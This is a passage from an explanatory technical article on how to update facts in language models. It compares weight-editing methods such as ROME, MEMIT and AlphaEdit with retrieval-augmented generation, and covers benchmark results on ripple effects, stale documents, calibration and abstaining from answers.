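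An edit can also make a model confabulate about the subject. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine, though the edit contained neither claim. The researchers warn that even after a successful edit, a model will guess plausible new facts that are likely to be false.

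### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together. It changes each layer's matrix by

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of $R$ are the gaps between those facts' desired and current values. $C_0$ measures how large existing keys are along each direction, scaled by a factor $\lambda$ that sets the weight of old associations.

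*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same goal, but ROME requires the new value exactly while MEMIT accepts a compromise between old and new. For a single new fact, MEMIT moves Calder's value by $a/(1+a)$ of the gap between the two, where $a = k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$. When $a = 9$, that is 90%. Increasing $\lambda$ protects old facts more strongly but weakens the edit. Making it ten times larger reduces $a$ to 0.9 and the movement to 47%.

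MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which keeps the change to each layer small. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it uses six layers. The first closes a sixth of the gap, the next closes a fifth of what remains, and so on, so each contributes about the same amount.

After MEMIT added 10,000 true facts to GPT-J in one batch, the model got 96.7% right in the original wording and 89.7% in a paraphrase. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When Meng and colleagues instead used ROME to add the same facts one after another, the model got 21.0% of the new facts right and 0.9% of the unrelated ones.

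*AlphaEdit* (2024) replaces the compromise with a stricter rule about old facts. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, give its update as

$$\Delta = RK^\top P\,\bigl(K_pK_p^\top P + KK^\top P + I\bigr)^{-1}.$$

$K$ and $R$ again hold the new keys and gaps. $P$ is a projection that removes every direction used by the keys of stored knowledge, so the change has no effect on those keys. $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits and limits how much the new change disturbs them. The identity matrix $I$ keeps the change small.

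Suppose keys had two coordinates and all stored facts used only the first. AlphaEdit could then change only the part of $W$ that multiplies the second coordinate. It could edit a fact about a company whose key was (0.8, 0.6), but not about one whose key was (1, 0). In practice, a threshold determines which directions count as unused, so stored facts are only approximately protected.

### Which answers about Calder Instruments change

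In all three methods, the key depends on the subject and not on the question. The prompts "Calder Instruments has its head office in" and "Calder Instruments has as its chief executive" are identical up to the end of the company's name, so the key there is the same and $W$ returns the same altered value for both. Neither $C$ nor $P$ can distinguish the two prompts. The answer about the head office stays unchanged only if the rest of the network does not use the part of the value that concerns the chief executive.

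This gives some predictions for an edit that contains only the sentence about Osei:

| Prompt | Should the answer change? | Likely effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive of Calder Instruments is … | Yes | Changes to Osei |
| The person who runs Calder Instruments is … | Yes | Usually changes to Osei |
| David Osei is the chief executive of … | Yes | Stays the same, because the key is Osei's |
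| Joan Pike is the chief executive of … | Yes | Still "Calder Instruments", because the key is Pike's |
| In January, the chief executive of Calder Instruments was … | No | Probably changes to Osei |
| Calder Instruments has its head office in … | No | May change, because the key is the same |
| The chief executive of a similar company is … | No | May shift towards Osei if the keys overlap |

Meng and colleagues confirm in their MEMIT paper that edits work in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. A model with only one of the Calder edits could therefore contradict itself, as could a model trained on documents that always mention the company first.

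### Tests of related facts

Researchers call an edit's effects on other facts *ripple effects*. RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests them with six criteria. Park and colleagues used it to test 100 single edits about popular entities, which tend to have many related facts. The examples below apply the criteria to Calder, and the scores are shares of correct answers.

| Criterion | Example | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
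|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which company does Osei run? | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Composition I | Where was Calder's chief executive born? | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Composition II | Who runs the company that makes a certain Calder product? | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Subject aliasing | Who runs the company, using its short name? | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Preservation | After an edit adds a director, who else is on the board? | 1.00 | 0.07 |
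| Relation specificity | Where is Calder's head office? | 0.60 | 0.22 |

AlphaEdit did well on preservation and badly on logical generalisation. A method can score well on preservation by changing the model very little, so a developer who looks only at that score will miss any contradictions.

The sample is small, and Park and colleagues' account of this test doesn't name the model. With one question per edit, a score near 0.20 would have a margin of error of about 0.08, so the two methods' results for logical generalisation are indistinguishable. MEMIT's scores also vary between studies. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested MEMIT on popular entities from the same benchmark with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its score for logical generalisation was almost the same, at 18.6%, but it scored 75.7% for subject aliasing and 31.2% for preservation. Low logical generalisation is therefore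 the firmer finding. Ordinary fine-tuning (19.2%) and LoRA (23.7%) also scored low on it, so the problem isn't specific to locate-and-edit methods.

Dong and colleagues also found a flaw in the benchmark that makes models look less consistent than they are. Some questions depend on an intermediate fact from an external database. Suppose the database gives Osei's birthplace as York, but the model has learned that he was born in Leeds. If the model correctly combines the edit with its own knowledge, it will answer "Leeds" when asked where the chief executive was born, and the benchmark will mark that answer wrong.

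*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of ripple effect in GPT-J, using a set of related facts that should change and a set that should not for each edit.

| Method | Implied facts updated | Facts disturbed that should have stayed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
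| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

PMET is a variant of MEMIT, and GLAME uses a knowledge graph to extend an edit to related facts. The last column shows disturbed facts, those the model had right before the edit and wrong afterwards, as a percentage of all facts in the set. That total includes facts the model never knew, so the share of known answers lost could be higher.

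AlphaEdit disturbed the most facts of the five methods, despite its projection. This may be because the facts that should have stayed the same include others about the edited subject, such as a person's nationality, which share the edited fact's key. Facts were also disturbed more often when their keys were close to the edited fact's key. Huang and colleagues treat this as a correlation because they didn't vary the distances experimentally.

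The average of 62.5% for implied facts is much higher than the scores near 20% for logical generalisation. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two measures cover different sets of facts. But a developer can't assume that an edit will also update related answers.

### Editing the implied facts as well

One response is to work out an edit's implications first and add them to the model too. ChainEdit takes rules from the Wikidata knowledge base, such as "the US first lady is the president's spouse", and keeps those that the language model rates as widely valid. When an edit triggers a rule, ChainEdit prompts the model for any missing detail and adds the resulting fact to the batch of edits. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised MEMIT's logical generalisation from 18.6% to 58.7%.

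However, the success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. Dong and colleagues attribute this drop to MEMIT's difficulty in editing several facts about the same subject, which share a key but need different values. A modified version of MEMIT raised the success rate to 98.2% and scored 61.5% on logical generalisation.

ChainEdit could also write a made-up fact into the weights. If the model hasn't learned who Osei's spouse is and generates a made-up name, the method may store that name as an implication of the edit. A developer should check each derived fact against a source before adding it.

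Huang and colleagues instead plan the new values for related facts together. Their method penalises values that differ sharply when their keys are close, and limits changes that would affect facts worth preserving. It improved propagation and preservation scores on RippleEdits by at least 7.0%. It also skips an edit when the planned values fail to produce the intended answers, which leaves the old fact in place.

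### Scores when the model writes its own answer

The high success rates for editing come partly from how researchers score the answers. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built a more realistic test called QAEdit from three question-answering datasets. They edited the model only on questions it had answered wrongly, so QAEdit tests whether editing corrects real errors, whereas CounterFact teaches falsehoods. Across six methods, Llama-2-7b-chat answered an average of 38.5% of these questions correctly after an edit, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring.

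The difference comes from four features of the usual scoring. The tester gives the model the same bare question used for the edit and, at each token, supplies the correct answer up to that point, a practice called *teacher forcing*. The tester cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one and gives credit for each matching token.

Suppose the correct answer is "David Osei", but an edited model would answer "Joan Pike", and each first or last name is one token. The model gets the first token wrong, but the tester replaces it with "David". If the model then predicts "Osei", it scores 50% for an answer it would not have given on its own.

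Yang, Sun and colleagues changed these features separately, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. Combining their results shows how the scores fall as the test becomes more realistic:

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| The model also writes its own answer | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| A judge model marks the answer right or wrong | 78.3% | 70.4% |
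| The model also decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Letting the model generate until it stopped on its own caused the largest drop. Edited models often gave the right answer and then continued with something repetitive, irrelevant or false. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, one model gave the target answer, "April 1st", then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. A test that cuts off the output at the target's length misses such confabulations, but a user would see them.

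### Damage from successive edits

A company that updates its model every week would apply edits on top of earlier ones. Yang, Sun and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 corrections, made one at a time. By the end, three models edited with ROME or MEMIT got at most 0.2% of the corrected questions right. A fine-tuning method averaged 40.5%, but its models kept at most about 20% of their answers to unrelated questions.

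MEMIT worked better when it made all the edits in one batch, though its success rate was still below 30%. In a smaller experiment with five batches of 20 edits, each new batch damaged earlier edits, and later edits were less likely to succeed even when first made.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes similar damage in GPT-J. Accuracy on neighbouring facts declined steadily as edits accumulated. ROME also lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did.

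Park and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, making 1,000 edits in ten batches. The edited model gave the new answer 97.3% of the time, but it still answered correctly on only 31.0% of the neighbouring facts it had previously got right. Its average score on six general language tests fell only from 63.4 to 62.2, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed this loss.

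They designed SUIT to reduce this damage. They found that the keys of different names share a large component, and that much of AlphaEdit's change acts on it. For neighbouring facts, this component accounted for 81% of the change's squared size. SUIT removes this component from each key before computing the edit, which cut that figure to 2% and raised the survival of neighbouring facts to 74.2%.

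The improvement shrinks as edits accumulate. After 5,000 edits, 19.5% of neighbouring facts survived with SUIT and 12.8% with AlphaEdit. On an easier test, which requires only that the true answer be more probable than the edited one, the same models score 83.2% and 61.7%. A model can pass that test while giving a third, false answer.

### One sentence leaves the other answers open

Better algorithms may not be enough, because editing requests are incomplete. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase et al., 2024) compares editing to belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational person should adjust existing beliefs to fit new information. If someone learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian or both something else. The new fact doesn't determine which earlier belief to give up. Editing requests also usually omit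 the source, evidence and context that a person would use to decide.

Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which the right revision was known. They trained a model with 83 million weights on 204 million tokens of statements derived from Wikidata, in which some facts made others more likely. A person's place of education, for example, affected the probability of each occupation:

$$p(\text{job}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\,p(\text{school}).$$

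Suppose an edit makes a model assign a 95% probability to a person having attended one school, and 60% of that school's students become politicians, compared with 10% from other schools. The probability that the person is a politician should then be 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 58%.

The edited model almost always gave the new school. But when the edit should have changed the most likely answer to the related question, the model gave the correct answer only 1% of the time. In one example, it gave a high probability to the sentence about a woman's new university but not to the statement that this sentence was true. Hase and colleagues edited the model with a very small form of LoRA, which earlier studies had found competitive with ROME. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

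The Calder edit is underspecified in the same way. "The chief executive of Calder Instruments is David Osei" fits at least three situations:

| What happened | Who ran Calder in January? | Does Pike run it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Osei replaced Pike in March | Pike | No |
| Osei had held the post for years and the model was wrong | Osei | No |
| Osei joined Pike as joint chief executive in March | Pike | Yes, with Osei |

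A method that receives only this sentence has the same input in all three cases. If it starts from the same model each time, it can't choose a different edit for each case, so it can't give the right answers in all three. It could use background knowledge to judge that a replacement is most likely and leave the model uncertain about the rest. That would be an honest response to the objection, but ROME's search for the most probable new answer does nothing to produce it.

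Questions about what else changes after an edit have definite answers only if the edit is described more fully, including the date and reason for the change. ChainEdit has this problem with family relations. If Alice and Carol become siblings, Alice may now have Carol's father, or Carol may now have Alice's, and the method leaves that choice to the user. Slocum and colleagues used long descriptions partly to settle such questions.

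Locate-and-edit methods have trouble using a fuller description. MEMIT doesn't accept two answers for the same subject and relation, so a developer would have to enter "chief executive in January" and "chief executive now" as separate relations. Both would still depend on Calder's key. AlphaEdit had to work from such descriptions when it was tested on belief depth, and its poor results suggest the same difficulty. A consistent update therefore needs both a fuller description and a way for the model to learn the description's parts together.

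## Retrieving the facts at the time of the question

Retrieval can give the model a full description of a change, such as the whole Calder Instruments press release, including the date of the handover and the information about Joan Pike. Weight editing has no good way to take in a description like this. And since retrieval doesn't change the weights, the update itself can't make the model forget anything.

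This arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), can still go wrong at several points. The model or the software around it has to decide whether to search, and the search has to find a useful passage. The model then has to judge whether the passage answers the question, weigh it against the knowledge stored in its weights, and cite it accurately. If neither source settles the question, the model should decline to answer.

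### Deciding whether to search

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. When a journalist from *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it hours later, it answered that the capture hadn't happened. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later, after searching the web. The model's training data ended in September 2024, and its developer is unlikely to have retrained it in two days, so CJR blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. The greater coverage available by then can't fully explain the change, because Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make the mistake in *Wired*'s test, as Marcus points out in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity also denied the capture, and suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation.

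*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, updated with tests from August 2026) measured how often this happens. The questions were about facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, such as who currently runs a company. Each model could search up to twice per question. For comparison, a fixed pipeline searched Google for every question and gave the same model a summary of the top two results.

| Model | Answered without searching | Correct, model decides | Correct, fixed pipeline |
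|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 7.9% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.1% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

The models got none of the questions right when they didn't search. The scoring doesn't distinguish false answers from refusals.

A model that decides for itself when to search needs some sign that its answer is out of date, and the results of Elbadry and colleagues suggest that its uncertainty will rarely provide one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which small open models had learned both the old and the new holder of a post but gave the old one. Adding a date to the question produced the new name in 61–81% of these cases. But attempts to detect the cases automatically did little better than chance (AUC 0.47–0.66), so a system couldn't rely on such a detector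 to trigger a search.

Telling the model today's date may help less than it seems to. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured which year a model treats as the present in two ways. They asked it what year it was and checked whether it continued phrases such as "In 2024 there" with a past or a future verb. Stating a year in the prompt changed the model's answer 94.6% of the time but changed the year implied by its verbs only 1.7% of the time. They didn't test whether the implied year affects decisions to search.

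Retrieval therefore depends partly on self-knowledge that other kinds of update can damage. After Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents about recent events, it refused questions about those events much less often. If the same caution also prompts a model to search, an update could make it search less, even for events the update didn't cover. This is an inference, which a developer could test by counting searches before and after the update. Making the software search for every factual question avoids the problem but takes more time and money.

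### Finding a useful passage

Skipped searches explain only part of the gap in the table. GPT-5 skipped the search on 7.9% of questions, but its score was 19.5 points below the fixed pipeline's. The two setups also used different search services, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's skill at searching.

In Kale, annotators sorted a sample of wrong answers that followed a search. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 44% came from poorly worded queries, 40% from outdated, weak or inadequate sources, and only 16% from failing to use the right information after finding it. A second search seldom made up for a bad first one. GPT-5 was right 81% of the time after one search but 69% after two, probably because it searched again mainly on hard questions.

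### Sufficient and insufficient text

A passage can be about the right subject without answering the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, separate the two. For a question $Q$ and retrieved text $C$,

$$C \text{ is sufficient for } Q \iff \text{there is a plausible answer } A' \text{ to } Q \text{ given the information in } C.$$

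The Calder press release is sufficient for answering who runs the company but not for answering the question about Pike's severance pay, even though there may be no more relevant document. Text that supports two different answers is also insufficient unless it gives the reader a way to choose between them.

The definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, so software can apply it when a question arrives. For the same reason, sufficient text can be wrong. Last year's annual report is sufficient for the question of who runs Calder because it names Pike as chief executive, although that is no longer true.

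Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example so that it could label whether a text was sufficient to answer a question. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult question-and-text pairs, compared with 81% for a check of whether the reference answer appeared in the text. The researchers then used it to label the text for 452 questions from FreshQA, which includes facts that change, and 500 each from Musique and HotpotQA, where many questions require combining several facts. The text was sufficient for 77% of the FreshQA questions and for fewer than half of the Musique and HotpotQA questions.

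The table shows results for the 115 pairs that people had labelled, 63 of them sufficient and 52 insufficient. The remaining answers were correct.

| Model | Sufficient text: wrong | Sufficient text: declined | Insufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
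| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest errors when the text was sufficient but was wrong more than a third of the time when it wasn't. A developer who tests a system only on questions that its documents can answer would miss the errors it makes when they can't. The samples are small, so each answer in the insufficient group changes the result by about two percentage points. All five models are also now old.

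Supplying retrieved text also made models decline less often overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without the text but only 18.6% of them with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop is intended, since the text often contains the answer.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), Google's account of the same research, reports more worrying figures for Gemma, which gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no text and 66.1% when it had insufficient text. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the first figure covers all the questions in a dataset, while the second covers only those for which the retrieved text fell short, which are probably harder. Still, a model that declined those harder questions when it had no text would have been more honest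 than one that answered them wrongly from insufficient text.

### Why incomplete text discourages declining

Joren and colleagues suggest that any relevant text may raise a model's confidence. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*: people mostly write down what they know. Pages about Calder Instruments will describe the handover, the board and perhaps Osei's salary, but few will mention that the company never disclosed Pike's severance pay. The model finds plenty of material on the subject, some of it including sums of money, but nothing to indicate that the answer is missing.

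Xie and colleagues sorted the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there wasn't one. Models declined to answer 16–20% of the time when given only the first kind and 89–99% of the time when given only the second. The documents weren't assigned at random, so some of that difference may come from the questions themselves. Only 13–22% of the retrieved documents described something as unknown.

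Their main experiment compared nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered the rate of correct abstention from about 54% to 48%. However, one small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the fall in abstention, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight went from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, and Kimi-K2's rate didn't fall. For most of these models, search reduced correct abstention only slightly, and the larger concern is that they answered about half of the unanswerable questions with or without it.

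More searching doesn't fix this. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini make up to 19 searches, its accuracy levelled off after about seven, but its abstention rate kept falling. Starting a conversation with answerable questions made another model less likely to decline an unanswerable one at the end.

Telling six models that they could decline to answer raised correct abstention from 50% to 60%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. Adding ten artificial documents per question stating that the answer was unknown raised abstention by less than 4 points, possibly because the search ranked those documents too low to be retrieved. A company that controls its own document store might do better, since it could state in the press release itself that it won't publish the severance figure.

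### Answering selectively

A system that declined to answer whenever a labeller judged the retrieved text insufficient would lose many correct answers. In the larger datasets, the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient text, often because they already knew the answer or the text lacked only one piece of it.

Joren and colleagues therefore combine the label with the model's own confidence. They fit a logistic regression to past answers,

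$$\log\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{1-P(\text{wrong})} = w_0 + w_1 c + w_2 s,$$

where $c$ is the model's self-rated confidence and $s$ is 1 for sufficient text and 0 otherwise. The system declines when the estimated risk is above a threshold, which the developer can set low for medical questions and higher for casual ones. The model that writes the answers needs no retraining.

The method raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10% compared with using confidence alone, depending on the model and dataset. On HotpotQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5 points when it answered about 70% of the questions. For a system that answers 700 of 1,000 questions, that would mean about 35 fewer false answers with no more refusals. Gemma showed no gain on Musique because the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight.

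The method can't catch an outdated page. If an outdated annual report names Pike and the model would also answer "Pike" without it, the text is sufficient and the confidence is high even though the answer is wrong.

### When the page and the weights disagree

After an update by retrieval, the weights still favour the old answer, so the model has to use the retrieved page over what it learned in training. It can fail by repeating an outdated answer or by replacing a correct answer with one from a false page.

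Earlier experiments disagreed about whether models more often keep their trained answer or follow a text that contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two of them. Models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in an experiment that swapped names in existing passages, leaving details that didn't fit the new name. They followed the text 96% of the time in another that used fluent text written to support the false answer.

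Jeripity Venkata then gave current models a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, followed by the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. The models knew only 52% and 62% of the answers beforehand, so in many cases they had no correct belief to override. But even when the models were reminded of their earlier answers, the false sentence displaced 98% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 93% of Claude's.

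The models resisted a false sentence more when they had already answered the question in an earlier turn. In that case, Claude followed the sentence 95% of the time for obscure facts and 72% for well-known ones. Resistance was right here, but a model may also resist a correct update, such as when a user asks who runs a famous company, gets the old name and then pastes in the announcement of a successor. Document order also mattered in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), where models given conflicting documents changed their answers less often when the confirming evidence came first.

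*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) cites findings that even large models can rely too heavily on the knowledge in their weights and disregard evidence that contradicts it.

Outdated real documents are a more likely hazard than invented ones. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, including the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to stop requiring judges to defer to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws. The researchers kept the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then showed it a document from before the change.

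The document overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's when the models were not told to trust it. Telling them to follow it raised those figures to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. The open models were far less likely to reject a good document than to accept a bad one, and followed the document 97–100% of the time when it was current.

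A developer can't easily fix this by telling the model which source to prefer. When Jeripity Venkata told models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6% of the time and Claude 8%. Llama 4 Maverick still followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. For a new fact, the same instruction would probably make the model reject the press release and answer "Joan Pike". The model needs a way to judge whether each page still applies.

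Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document but dated the question either before or after the guidance changed. The models' answers shifted only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. The larger models could apply a stated expiry date but seldom worked out from the dates alone that a document had expired.

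### Confidence after a search

Searching can raise a model's stated confidence even when it doesn't help. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in three forms: without tools, with a prompt that let it use tools, and after reinforcement learning to use them. They compared its stated confidence on questions that all three forms got wrong.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
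|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| MATH-500 | Running code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised the model's confidence in false answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A crash shows that something is wrong with a program, but a search nearly always returns pages that look useful. The study tested only one small model, and the search and code tests used different kinds of question.

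Kale found that search worsened calibration in larger commercial models as well. On 783 questions about older facts, allowing search raised GPT-5's expected calibration error from 0.10 to 0.17 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.08 to 0.21. The figures only partly support Kale's description of this as overconfidence. GPT-5-mini's error rose from 0.10 to 0.27 while its accuracy rose from 52.3% to 84.6%. Even if it had claimed complete certainty every time, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by only about 0.15, so the rest of the error must come from answers that were right more often than its confidence implied.

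Training can reduce the problem. Xuan and colleagues rewarded search agents for stating honest confidence as well as for correct answers. If $q$ is the stated confidence, and both parts of the calibration reward have the same weight $\beta$, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ -\beta q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the agent states a confidence of $q$, the expected reward changes with $q$ at the rate $2\beta(p-q)$, so it is highest when $q = p$. Across three models with 3 to 7 billion weights, this kind of training cut calibration error by up to 68% compared with baseline methods and kept accuracy competitive.

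However, the reward doesn't train an agent to decline to answer. With honest confidence, the expected reward is $p + \beta p^2$, which is positive even for a guess that is very unlikely to be right. An agent trained this way could still make up a figure for Pike's severance pay, as long as it reported low confidence. That is honest only if the product shows the confidence to the user.

### Citing sources

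A citation lets a reader check an answer, but the model can cite a page that doesn't support what it wrote. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), an early field study at Stanford, tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve from the companies' own legal databases. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. These errors included false statements of law and claims that the cited source didn't support. A lawyer may be more inclined to trust the second kind of error because the cited case is real and the link works.

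The later tests of general chatbots suggest that failures occur earlier in the process. ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture apparently began when it failed to search, and most of the errors Kale examined came from bad queries or bad sources. Checking a citation won't always reveal these errors. If a model says that Joan Pike runs Calder and cites last year's annual report, the report will support the claim even if she has since left. Showing each source's date beside the answer would give readers a better chance of noticing that the source is out of date.

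### Correcting and withdrawing a source

Retrieval's great advantage is that people can inspect and change what the model reads. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that knowledge stored in weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to its source, while a developer can update a document store separately from the model. If the press release gave the wrong start date for Osei, Calder can replace the file the same day. A model trained on thousands of documents containing the wrong date would need more training, and until then it might produce arguments for that date.

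Retrieval can also help with facts already covered in training. In experiments by Singh and colleagues with models of up to 3 billion weights, retrieving documents from the pretraining data gave 72–92% of the benefit of retrieving new ones.

These benefits depend on someone maintaining the store. Adding a correction beside the old document may not be enough. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) describes a model that often repeated an outdated fact even with the correction in the same context. When an update named the question, the model also adopted it nearly as often when it was false as when it was true, so anyone who can add documents to the store can change the model's answers.

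Ranking newer documents higher helps a little. A ranking method that took account of dates and signs that a document had been replaced reduced the errors Ahmed and colleagues measured by 4.6 to 10 points, provided the dates were accurate. Withdrawing the old document is more reliable when it was simply wrong. But Calder's old annual report was right when it was published, and the model may need it to say who was in charge in January. The results with explicit expiry dates suggest keeping the report and adding a line at the top saying that Pike was chief executive until March.

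## Teaching a model to recognise what it does not know

Even a well-kept document store won't contain Joan Pike's severance pay, because the company never published it. When neither the documents nor the weights supply an answer, the model has to recognise the gap and say so if it is to reply honestly. Developers can train for this, but the training conflicts with teaching new facts. An update also changes what the model doesn't know, and its confidence may not change to match.

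### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues show that declining is never the best choice under this rule. Suppose the model has a probability $p$ of being right and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A guess then earns, on average,

$$p - c\,(1-p),$$

while declining earns zero. With no penalty, a guess earns $p$, which beats zero however small $p$ is. To make answering pay only above some confidence $t$, Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at $c = t/(1-t)$. That is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 3 points for a threshold of 75%.

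| Chance of being right | Guess, no penalty | Guess, 1-point penalty | Guess, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. Under ordinary scoring, which counts only right answers, o4-mini is two points ahead. If each wrong answer also loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

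Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They want test designers to penalise wrong answers in these benchmarks, because a separate honesty test would have little influence beside them. They also want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues again blame accuracy-based tests for rewarding unwarranted guesses.

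Rewards during training have the same effect. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. As the questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if declining also scored −3, and declined more often if declining scored 0. By the formula above, when declining scores 0, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 60% likely to be right.

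### Training on "I don't know"

In supervised fine-tuning, developers can write admissions of ignorance into the training answers. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the dataset in which their SliCK procedure had classified half the question-answer pairs as Unknown. They replaced the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know" and left the Known pairs unchanged.

With early stopping, the retrained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original pairs answered everything and got 43.0% right. Those two accuracy figures cover different sets of questions, so it is easier to compare the models per 100 questions asked:

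| Answers to Unknown training questions | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
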